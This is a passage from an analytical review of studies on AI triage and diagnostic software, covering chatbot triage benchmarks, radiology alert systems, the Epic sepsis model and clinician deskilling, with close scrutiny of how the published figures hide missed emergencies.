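Newer systems read the record as text and can suggest a diagnosis for almost any patient. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), a Harvard-led study, compared OpenAI's o1-preview with physicians. Part of the study used 76 real cases from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and the physicians each gave second opinions based on the information available at three points: triage, the first physician evaluation, and admission.

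Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that at triage, when the record is shortest, the model gave an accurate diagnosis for 67.1% of the 76 patients (51), compared with 50.0% to 55.3% (38 to 42) for the physicians. With so few cases, the size of the lead is uncertain, but the study also found the model ahead on several sets of written cases. The model dates from 2024, and there is little reason to think its successors diagnose worse. The preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), and the version in *Science* dropped the word "Superhuman".

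Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to the press release's claim about "emergency room decisions". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the task was to list possible diagnoses as a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. This difference matters for triage because a nurse can put a patient with chest pain at level 2 without knowing whether the cause is a heart attack or a torn aorta, and a program can correctly name a rare disease but be wrong about whether the patient can wait an hour. In the ELICITED benchmark, even much newer models often under-triaged patients.

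The comparison was also limited to text, which deprived the physicians of their usual advantage. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* mentions that clinicians rely on bedside assessment and the interpretation of images, which are difficult for current systems. The model did not examine anyone, but it benefited from a nurse who had examined the patients and chosen which symptoms and measurements to write down. If a department used the model to replace that nurse's questions, it would get a different and possibly worse record.

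The Danish trial exposed the largest gap. A better second opinion helps a patient only if someone reads it in time, believes it when it is right, rejects it when it is wrong, and acts differently as a result. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that Brodeur's team sees an urgent need for controlled trials. The Copenhagen method would suit such trials. Researchers would run the model on every arriving patient, show its output to staff for a random half, and measure how soon the sickest patients in each half get treatment. They would have to decide who counts as sickest from what staff recorded at the door, before the model's output could affect anyone's care.

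## Tests of AI triage in primary care and for patients at home

A patient at the lowest triage level in an emergency department still sees a clinician before going home, but someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom and is told it is fine to monitor at home may see nobody. The answer then works like rule-out triage, except that no clinic has a record of the case and nobody will invite the patient back, so the patient has to notice if the illness gets worse and ask again.

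The software also has less information than it would in an emergency department, because no nurse has examined the patient or recorded vital signs. It has only what the patient thinks to type, and the patient, who is untrained, then decides whether to follow the advice.

Many people now seek health information or care online. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. In England, patients sent general practices 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*).

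### ChatGPT Health on sixty written cases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. A team at Mount Sinai in New York started testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex and adding or leaving out two statements. One statement gave someone else's opinion of the symptoms ("My friend said it's nothing serious"), and the other described an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance.

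Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide the right advice for each vignette. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer, with these results:

| Right advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
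| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

In 33 of the 64 emergency responses, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It never sent a patient with a minor complaint to the emergency department, but it often recommended a doctor's appointment that the physicians considered unnecessary. It did so in 61 of 64 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms, and in 22 of 64 when it included findings. Most people at home have no test results, so the first figure better reflects their situation. Some of that caution is reasonable. ChatGPT Health advised a man with a sore throat to stay at home when his message included a negative strep test, and usually told him to see a doctor when it didn't. The physicians chose the same right answer for both versions, although the missing test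 would matter to many doctors.

Statements from friends and relatives had a smaller effect than the paper's odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. In the borderline vignettes, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a statement and 3.3% without one. Some of the statements were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the shifts after a statement stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In the clear-cut vignettes that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with a statement (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The test therefore found anchoring in borderline cases, but no evidence that a dismissive relative makes ChatGPT Health miss a clear emergency.

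ChatGPT Health can also show a banner with a crisis line when someone mentions suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the symptoms alone and in none of the 16 responses once the message included normal test results. Overall, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to patients who had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) to the other patients. Ramaswamy's team calls this pattern inverted because the banner was less likely for patients at higher risk, but the counts show inconsistency more clearly than inversion.

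### Two illnesses behind the headline

The four emergency vignettes describe only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses are for asthma and the other 5 are for ketoacidosis with laboratory results. The researchers also tested stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a torn aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including those responses in the main result would have lowered the under-triage rate to 33 in 192, or about one in six.

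In Ramaswamy's published peer-review exchange (2026), a referee made the related point that the 960 responses amount to far fewer than 960 separate tests, because changing the patient's race, sex or circumstances rarely changed the advice. For emergencies, the test is closer to a sample of six illnesses, one of which the tool nearly always under-triaged.

The asthma patient, a 36-year-old man, has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used his inhaler four times with partial relief. In the version of the case that includes findings, his peak flow, a measure of how fast he can breathe out, is 62% of his personal best, and the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly raised. ChatGPT Health's explanations described the raised carbon dioxide as an early warning sign, but then treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers consider his condition impending respiratory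 failure, which no experienced clinician would leave until the next day.

### The same cases in other formats

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold. According to Medical Economics, the company also said the tool is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The Mount Sinai prompt did not allow follow-up questions. Under its instructions, the tool had to use only the information in the message, choose one of four letters and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

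In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such rules matter. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they work, so they used six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran the basic version of each of the 60 vignettes (a white man, with no added statements) twice on each model with the original prompt. They also had the vignettes rewritten in a patient's words, without changing the facts, and asked for either a free answer or a single letter. Two AI judges assigned the free answers to the four levels.

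The table shows how many responses fell short of sending the emergency patient to the emergency department. A range means that the judges disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt, all 16 variants | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma with findings | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
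| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with findings | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The rate for the free answers is almost the same as the Mount Sinai rate, but the answers are less alarming than that rate makes them seem. For the symptom-only asthma case, the models advised being seen the same day, within hours, at an urgent care centre or an emergency department. The scale has no level for "today", so the judges recorded this as "within 24–48 hours". A physician reviewed two of the free answers to the symptom-only emergencies and considered the advice appropriate and safe.

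An earlier experiment by the same team, with its own 17 scenarios, found the opposite effect. When given an asthma case and asked to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered freely, both recommended it every time. Across the two experiments, which covered eleven model configurations and six formats, neither letter answers nor free answers were consistently safer.

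In the first version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues reported only that experiment and attributed the failures to the format. They have since narrowed their claim. Each format produced a new response, so they can't tell how much of any difference between formats comes from the advice and how much from the scoring.

### What survives of each side

The 52% averages two illnesses, and clinicians disagree about one of them, so it is not an estimate of how often chatbots under-triage emergencies. Fraile Navarro's reviewing physician did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. That is one physician's opinion against three, but the asthma case accounts for most of the misses.

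However, the reply doesn't rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, the six other models sent the asthma patient with findings to the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16. The wording and answer format were the same, so the format alone cannot explain the difference. ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which may be the reason. Its 5 misses on ketoacidosis with laboratory results are harder to compare, because they occurred in variants that the other models weren't given. On the four basic vignettes, ChatGPT Health missed one emergency, the asthma case with findings.

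Both teams scored a single reply. In the second study, 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the model didn't know. A typical answer to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis was to check blood sugar and ketones now and go to the emergency department if they were high. This is sensible for someone with a meter, but it leaves the last step of triage to the patient, and neither study shows how patients handle it.

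More recent models do better on written cases but still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Six models averaged 89% accuracy in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the cases were emergencies, so a program that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50%. In a small comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while England's older NHS 111 online symptom checker referred one of them, a sudden attack of glaucoma, for a phone call with a nurse.

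### A short instruction to be safe

A developer who worries about missed emergencies can instruct the model to be careful, and CARE-Bench shows how this affects unnecessary escalation. Hua and colleagues built the benchmark from 500 cases based on real medical conversations and consultations. Each case reveals the patient's story in up to three stages. After each stage, the right response is to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 of these stages, first with only the patient's words and then with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

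In the table, missed care means the patient needed a clinician and the response didn't recommend one. Unnecessary care means the response recommended a clinician when it should have asked a question or advised self-care. Each cell gives the rate without the instruction, then the rate with it.

| | Missed care | Unnecessary care | Urgent cases not sent to urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 11 models | 31% → 14% | 41% → 49% | 27% → 24% |
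| Mistral Large 3 | 47% → 8% | 16% → 43% | 26% → 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% → 6% | 43% → 57% | 16% → 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6% → 18% | 62% → 35% | 16% → 24% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 7% → 4% | 64% → 59% | 6% → 20% |

For most models, the instruction worked much like a lower threshold. The trade-off was fairly good on average, with about 24 fewer cases of missed care and 10 more of unnecessary care across the 269 stages. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction, so a developer can't assume that the word "safe" makes a model more cautious. Gemini Flash Lite reduced both missed and unnecessary care, but its failures to recommend urgent care more than tripled. Five of the 11 models got worse on this measure, which a single accuracy score wouldn't show.

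The instruction helped less when the patient's message was too vague for any advice. The models asked for more information in 19% of these responses without the instruction and 33.5% with it. They usually recommended a routine appointment instead. A real patient who writes "I feel dizzy" and gets that answer may close the app before mentioning that one arm is weak.

GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and also classified the responses, which weakens any comparison between it and other models. In a sample of responses, one human reviewer agreed with 95% of its classifications and another with 85%. They disagreed with it mostly over responses that mixed questions with advice, so the figures on asking questions are less certain than those on urgent care.

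### A perfect score that hides downgraded emergencies

The choice of score can hide under-triage even when the vignettes and answers are clear. In *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) tested three models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to Nigerian primary health centres. The model had to decide whether the health centre should treat the patient, refer them to hospital the same day or refer them immediately. Gabriel and Olawuyi's earlier safety score counted either referral as safe in an emergency, whereas the stricter version requires an immediate one.

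| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies safe by the lenient score | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Emergencies referred immediately | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 23 of 100 |
| "Refer today" patients kept at the health centre | 4 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| "Refer today" patients referred immediately | 51 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Mild cases correctly kept at the health centre | 21 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

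Llama 3.1 8B recommended a less urgent referral than needed for 77 of 100 emergencies, such as meningitis and sepsis, but still got a perfect lenient score. A program that answered "refer today" for every patient would get the same score. Both scores also ignore the middle group, where Llama 3.3 70B recommended health centre care for 21 patients who should have gone to hospital that day.

The choice between the two larger models depends on how much spare capacity the hospital has. Compared with Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses 17 fewer patients who needed a referral that day, but refers 27 more patients too urgently. A health service that would accept two such referrals to avoid one miss should prefer Claude, though a service with a single overcrowded hospital might not.

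Gabriel and Olawuyi make the same argument by ranking the models under three sets of costs. Their totals don't follow from the one cost table they publish, so the counts above are a better guide. They work for Iyawo Health, which sells a triage platform to such health centres, but their finding about the lenient score counts against their earlier benchmark.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

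All of these tests leave out the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical scenarios and choose among five options, from self-care to an ambulance. Three physicians had agreed on the right choice for each scenario. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or the NHS website. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

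| | Models alone | People using the models | People using their usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care | 56.3% | at most 44.2% | no significant difference from people using the models |
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | at most 34.5% | significantly more often than people using the models |

The chatbots did not measurably help people choose care, and people who used them were worse at naming what might be wrong. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

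When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with a participant, they did so about 69% of the time, often because people left out details. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and in 9 of those 16 the missing symptoms never came up. More information was lost after the models replied. They suggested 2.2 conditions on average, only a third of them relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

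The models date from 2024, and today's are better at diagnosis and triage. They may also be better at asking questions, although CARE-Bench suggests that they still ask too rarely. The participants felt no pain or fear and earned £2.25, so they may have tried less hard than a sick person would. But they had a written description of their symptoms, which real patients do not have.

The study gives the most direct evidence on how well results on vignettes predict results in real use. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. Scores on medical exam questions also predicted users' results poorly. In several scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of the related exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Simulated patients, played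 by a language model in place of the participants, chose the right care 57% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

A vignette can show that a model mishandles a case even when given all the relevant facts, which is a good reason to fix the model. A high score shows only that the advice would serve patients well if they reported everything relevant and followed it. The score can't be converted into an expected number of missed emergencies, because the drop in accuracy when patients use the model varies widely between scenarios.

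### Online triage in general practice

Evidence from real patients in primary care is scarce and mostly about older software. *AI Triage in Primary Care* discusses a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, none of which used real patient data from primary care. Alamoudi and colleagues also accepted tools that follow fixed rules and found four studies, but none tested machine learning or a language model.

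| Country | Comparison | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Nurse's assessment of 877 patients | 17.2% |
| Netherlands | Telephone nurse's advice to 126 patients | 11% |
| Canada | Physician's assessment of 581 patients | 2%, counting only misses that could cause harm |
| United States | Emergency department visits within 48 hours | 2 of 16 visits |

The different definitions make an average meaningless. When Alamoudi's team pooled three of the studies, 91% of the triage decisions were safe, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 99.5%. The Finnish study reports that 97.6% of its decisions were safe, even though the tool matched the nurse's level in only 54% of cases. Like the lenient Nigerian score, this figure counts many under-triaged patients as safe. But the researchers individually reviewed the 21 most serious disagreements and found no patient whose safety had suffered.

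Newer services publish more about convenience than safety. Rapid Health's Smart Triage, which patients can now use through the NHS App, sorts requests and offers appointments. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* reports that average waits fell from 11 days to 3 and peak-hour calls fell by 47%. Shorter waits limit the harm when an urgent patient is wrongly rated low-urgency, but these figures don't show how many patients this happened to. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on a public symptom checker and records what users intended to do next, which may differ from what they did.

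Some services keep a clinician involved. Healthdirect, Australia's public health advice service, had a nurse repeat every triage decision while it evaluated its AI system, according to The Medical Republic's *AI triage works, sending people to the right care, Healthdirect finds*. England's urgent-care phone line has long worked in two steps. A call handler without clinical training follows a computer program, and a clinician then reassesses many callers. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* finds the first step too cautious to use alone, because it would direct many people to emergency departments and ambulances they don't need. The clinician corrects most of this over-triage, at a small risk of under-triaging someone the program had rated correctly.

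*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) sets out a rapid evaluation of such systems in the NHS. The most important measure is how many people come to serious harm after a low-urgency answer, but none of the four studies in Alamoudi's review assessed adverse events. Small studies could not rule out a worrying rate even if they assessed harm. If none of the 877 Finnish patients had come to harm, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 290, with 95% confidence. Applied to England's 8.3 million online requests in a month, that upper limit would mean about 28,000 people harmed.

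## What hospital records show after installation

Hospitals that install triage software record what it flagged, what the radiologist reported and what happened to the patient. These records cover ordinary patients over several years, far longer than the experiments on clinicians. But the software's effect is hard to isolate, because patients, staffing and workload also change over those years, and hospitals usually don't randomize which patients get the software.

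### Five years of flags for lung clots

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studies a program that checks chest CT scans for pulmonary embolism. A US academic health system installed it at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. The program moves each flagged scan to the top of the worklist and shows an orange alert with a preview and a heat map. An unflagged scan gets only a grey mark.

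The researchers had 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, including 53,880 with both an AI output and a radiologist's diagnosis. Their percentages give these counts for every 10,000 such scans:

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 892 | 174 |
| Unflagged | 157 | 8,777 |

Radiologists rejected 16% of the flags but disagreed with only about 2% of the negative outputs. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative outputs more readily, but because clots are rare, such a gap would appear even if they didn't. They cite a meta-analysis in which software of this kind has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. If 10% of scans show a clot, a radiologist who is always right would reject 59% of that software's flags and disagree with 1.5% of its negative outputs.

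Radiologists diagnosed 157 clots in the unflagged scans, 15% of their total, so they were still searching scans with a grey mark. As in AITIC, the number of cases that both the radiologists and the system missed is unknown.

### Learning or deference

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of negative outputs throughout.

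Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' later results that many of the flags they used to reject were correct. Or they may have started checking flags less carefully, which would be automation bias.

Suppose 12 of every 100 flags are false, and in the first year radiologists reject those 12 along with 18 real clots. If they learn, they might reject only the 12 false flags in the second year. If they start deferring to the system, they might reject 5 false flags and 7 real clots. The rejection rate is 12% either way, but the deferential radiologists accept the other 7 false flags and diagnose clots in 7 people who have none. Those people may take blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

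Experts who don't know the AI's output could distinguish learning from deference by rereading a sample of flagged scans from each year. Both should lead radiologists to accept more flags for real clots, but only deference should lead them to accept more false flags. Randomly suppressing some alerts, as in the Danish emergency-call trial, would show how the alerts affect diagnoses. The researchers also plan to estimate the software's effects using their records of blood-thinner orders and bleeding, together with the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

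A third possibility is that the software began to produce fewer false flags. The researchers write that its core functions stayed the same while the vendor improved the interface. But if radiologists accept 18 more of every 100 flags, and the program flags 11% of scans, the share of scans diagnosed with a clot should rise by about 2 percentage points. The monthly share varied between 7% and 14%, with no visible overall change. That variation could hide a 2-point rise, but yearly totals would probably reveal it. If the share stayed flat, fewer false flags would explain the falling rejection rate better than either learning or deference.

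The steady 2–3% doesn't rule out automation bias, because radiologists may have started reading unflagged scans less carefully as soon as the software arrived. To test this, the researchers could run the same software on the 54,150 scans from before installation. If radiologists had diagnosed clots in 4% of the earlier scans that the software left unflagged, compared with 2% of unflagged scans now, they would probably be missing clots they used to find.

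Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of their flags and others almost none. Some of this spread must be chance, because the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans had a median of 7 scans each, too few to expect even one flag. A radiologist with a single flag can only have a rejection rate of 0% or 100%.

Follow-up scans don't establish whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first scan. Some patients were diagnosed with a clot by a radiologist on a scan the AI hadn't flagged, then had a second scan within 30 days. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the second scan showed no clot. The published percentages suggest there were only 48 such patients, and treatment may have dissolved a real clot before the second scan.

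### Time, volume and deaths

| | Before installation | After installation |
|---|---|---|
| Order to diagnosis, clot found | 3.23 hours | 3.61 hours |
| Order to diagnosis, no clot found | 3.61 hours | 3.72 hours |
| Scans per radiologist per month | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Patients who died within 30 days | 4.34% | 5.13% |
| Patients who died within a year | 11.71% | 11.84% |

Patients with a clot waited about 23 minutes longer for a diagnosis after installation, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe the time to diagnosis as stable. Before installation, these patients waited 23 minutes less than patients without a clot. Afterwards the difference was only 7 minutes, when worklist prioritisation should have increased it.

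This is probably because the alerts came too late to change the order of reading. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was already open, so the program worked mostly as a second check. In the FDA group's queueing study, the wait for patients with clots fell by 22 minutes in working hours at the Chicago hospital, which may have had longer queues or earlier alerts.

The doubling of scans per radiologist is weak evidence of higher productivity. Ten scans a month is one every three days, a small part of a radiologist's work. The number also rises when doctors order more of these scans or fewer radiologists share them. The paper's 16% increase in total volume comes from comparing more than seven years of scans before installation at the main sites with about five years after it, so it greatly understates growth in monthly workload.

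Deaths within 30 days rose by 0.79 percentage points, more than five times the standard error, although the abstract reports "no change in patient mortality". That is about 330 more deaths among 42,028 patients than expected at the earlier rate. There is little reason to blame the software, because Covid-19 arrived a few months after the first installations and the share of scans ordered in emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. But these changes also mean the figures can't show that the software was safe.

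### Brain haemorrhage

Studies of triage for bleeding inside the skull have also found little gain in speed. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Savage, Tanwar and colleagues tested Aidoc's program at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The study covered nearly 10,000 head scans from 2021, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues compared 4,450 examinations from before and after a hospital in Basel installed such a tool. A University of Washington study included more than 20,000 emergency visits, according to Yesil's (2026) summary, *AI Head CT Triaging Cuts ER Delays*.

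| Time to report | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama, scans with a bleed | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |
| Basel | 60 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Washington | 214 minutes | 201 minutes |

Enesco reports in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* that the Alabama radiologists' specificity was 99.8% without AI and 99.3% with it. With AI, they wrongly reported a bleed in about 7 of every 1,000 patients who didn't have one, instead of 2, as would be expected if they sometimes followed a false flag. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that triage algorithms can slow radiologists down because they have to check every detection.

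Whether the Basel study shows an improvement depends on which interval is measured. Reports took 3 minutes longer, but the time to communicate a finding fell from 70 minutes to 63. Yee presented the study as a success in *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*. The tool found 87.2% of all bleeds but only 69.2% of subdural ones. If it speeds up care for the patients it flags, nearly a third of those with a subdural bleed won't benefit.

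Some of the more impressive figures don't show whether the AI sped up care. In Washington, the median time to reach a hospital bed was 423.5 minutes for patients with flagged scans and 523 for those with unflagged scans, but hospitals have reason to hurry patients with a brain bleed even without AI. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports that the AI took 11.9 minutes on average and the radiologists 70.9, but that difference doesn't show that any patient was treated sooner.

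### What else changes when software arrives

If a hospital's reports take an hour both before and after it installs software, the software may have done nothing, or it may have offset a growing delay. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026) describes an analysis of 2.9 million outpatient examinations of US Medicare patients, in which the time from scan to interpretation rose by 27% between 2023 and 2024. A hospital whose reporting time stayed the same over that period might have been doing well.

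Crediting the software with every improvement is the opposite mistake. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that in *Machine Learning and Improved Quality Metrics in Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage*, a study of 24,996 head scans, emergency visits for patients without a bleed fell from 471 minutes to 425. Flagged scans would move ahead of theirs in the queue, so something other than earlier reading probably shortened their visits. The review also cites a study by Petry and colleagues in which hospital stays for brain bleeds fell from 10.9 days to 9.6. Saving a few minutes in the reading queue seems unlikely to shorten a stay by more than a day. Petry's team also tracked patients with hip fractures, a useful comparison because a change in their stays would point to something other than the software.

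The group of patients counted can change too. *Artificial Intelligence-based automated CT brain interpretation to accelerate treatment for acute stroke* measured time to treatment at a hospital in rural India before and after it started using AI. The researchers had to exclude patients with no documented significant treatment, who made up 15 of 99 patients before and 67 of 185 after. If the patients excluded from the second period were also those with the slowest care, leaving them out would make treatment look faster even if nothing had improved.

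Hospitals may also overlook patients outside the software's approved group. The radiologist Marla Sammer asked in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) what happens to patients who don't get triaged. If a haemorrhage program covers only adults, a child with a bleed waits behind every flagged adult, and an average for flagged patients doesn't include that child.

### A check for overlooked liver tumours

Software that checks a radiologist's finished reading can produce direct evidence of benefit, because each correction is on record. In a study in *Nature Medicine*, Alibaba's DAMO Academy, Shengjing Hospital and their partners tested an AI called LiON on contrast-enhanced CT scans. *两个月发现15例漏诊，达摩院肝癌AI模型登上顶刊* (Zhao, 2026) reports that when LiON disagreed with the first radiologist, a senior radiologist reviewed the case and could refer it to a team of specialists. In a 65-year-old with a history of bladder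 cancer and normal liver tests, the first radiologist saw only a calcification, but the AI correctly identified a metastasis, a tumour that had spread from elsewhere.

Yesil (2026), in *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors*, gives the results for the two-month trial:

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients | 10,333 |
| Overlooked lesions found | 51 |
| Reports amended | 37 |
| Referrals to a specialist team | 22 |
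| Malignant lesions | 15 |

That is about one overlooked cancer for every 690 patients. Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026) reports that the detections changed these patients' treatment plans, while Caixin's *解药｜如何在AI辅助下诊断早期肝癌？* (2026) reports that four patients' treatment changed immediately. Both can be true if the other patients' treatment changed later.

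These figures don't include how many disagreements the senior radiologists had to review. They would have reviewed about 7 cases for each cancer found if the AI disagreed on 1% of patients, and about 34 if it disagreed on 5%. The trial also had no control group. The first radiologists may have read less carefully because they knew the AI would check their work. If so, they would have caught some of the 15 cancers themselves had there been no AI.

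A randomised trial that began in August 2026 could test this. Tundra Space's *A Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial of AI-Assisted Reading* describes a plan for 40,000 patients, with AI available at each centre on some days and not on others. On AI days, the radiologist must save an unaided assessment before seeing the output. Comparing those assessments with readings from days without AI would show whether radiologists read less carefully when they expect a check. The revisions they make after seeing the output would show how often they follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong.

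### The Epic sepsis alert

Hundreds of hospitals can be using an alert before anyone outside the company that makes it publishes a count of the cases it misses. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, using a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended.

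| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 |
| Unflagged | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all patients, and only one flag in eight was correct. Its area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. An alert could have helped most when clinicians had not treated a patient with sepsis promptly with antibiotics. The model flagged 183 such patients, only 7% of all those with sepsis.

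Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the news site STAT, the company advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. In 2024, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the original model had depended on such clues. Its area under the curve was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, the figure fell to 0.47, no better than chance. A correct sepsis alert can still come too late to help, like the clot alerts that appeared after the radiologist had opened the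 scan.

### Losing skill without the software

Clinicians who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it, which would matter whenever the software fails or misses a case. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, still did some examinations without it.

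| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
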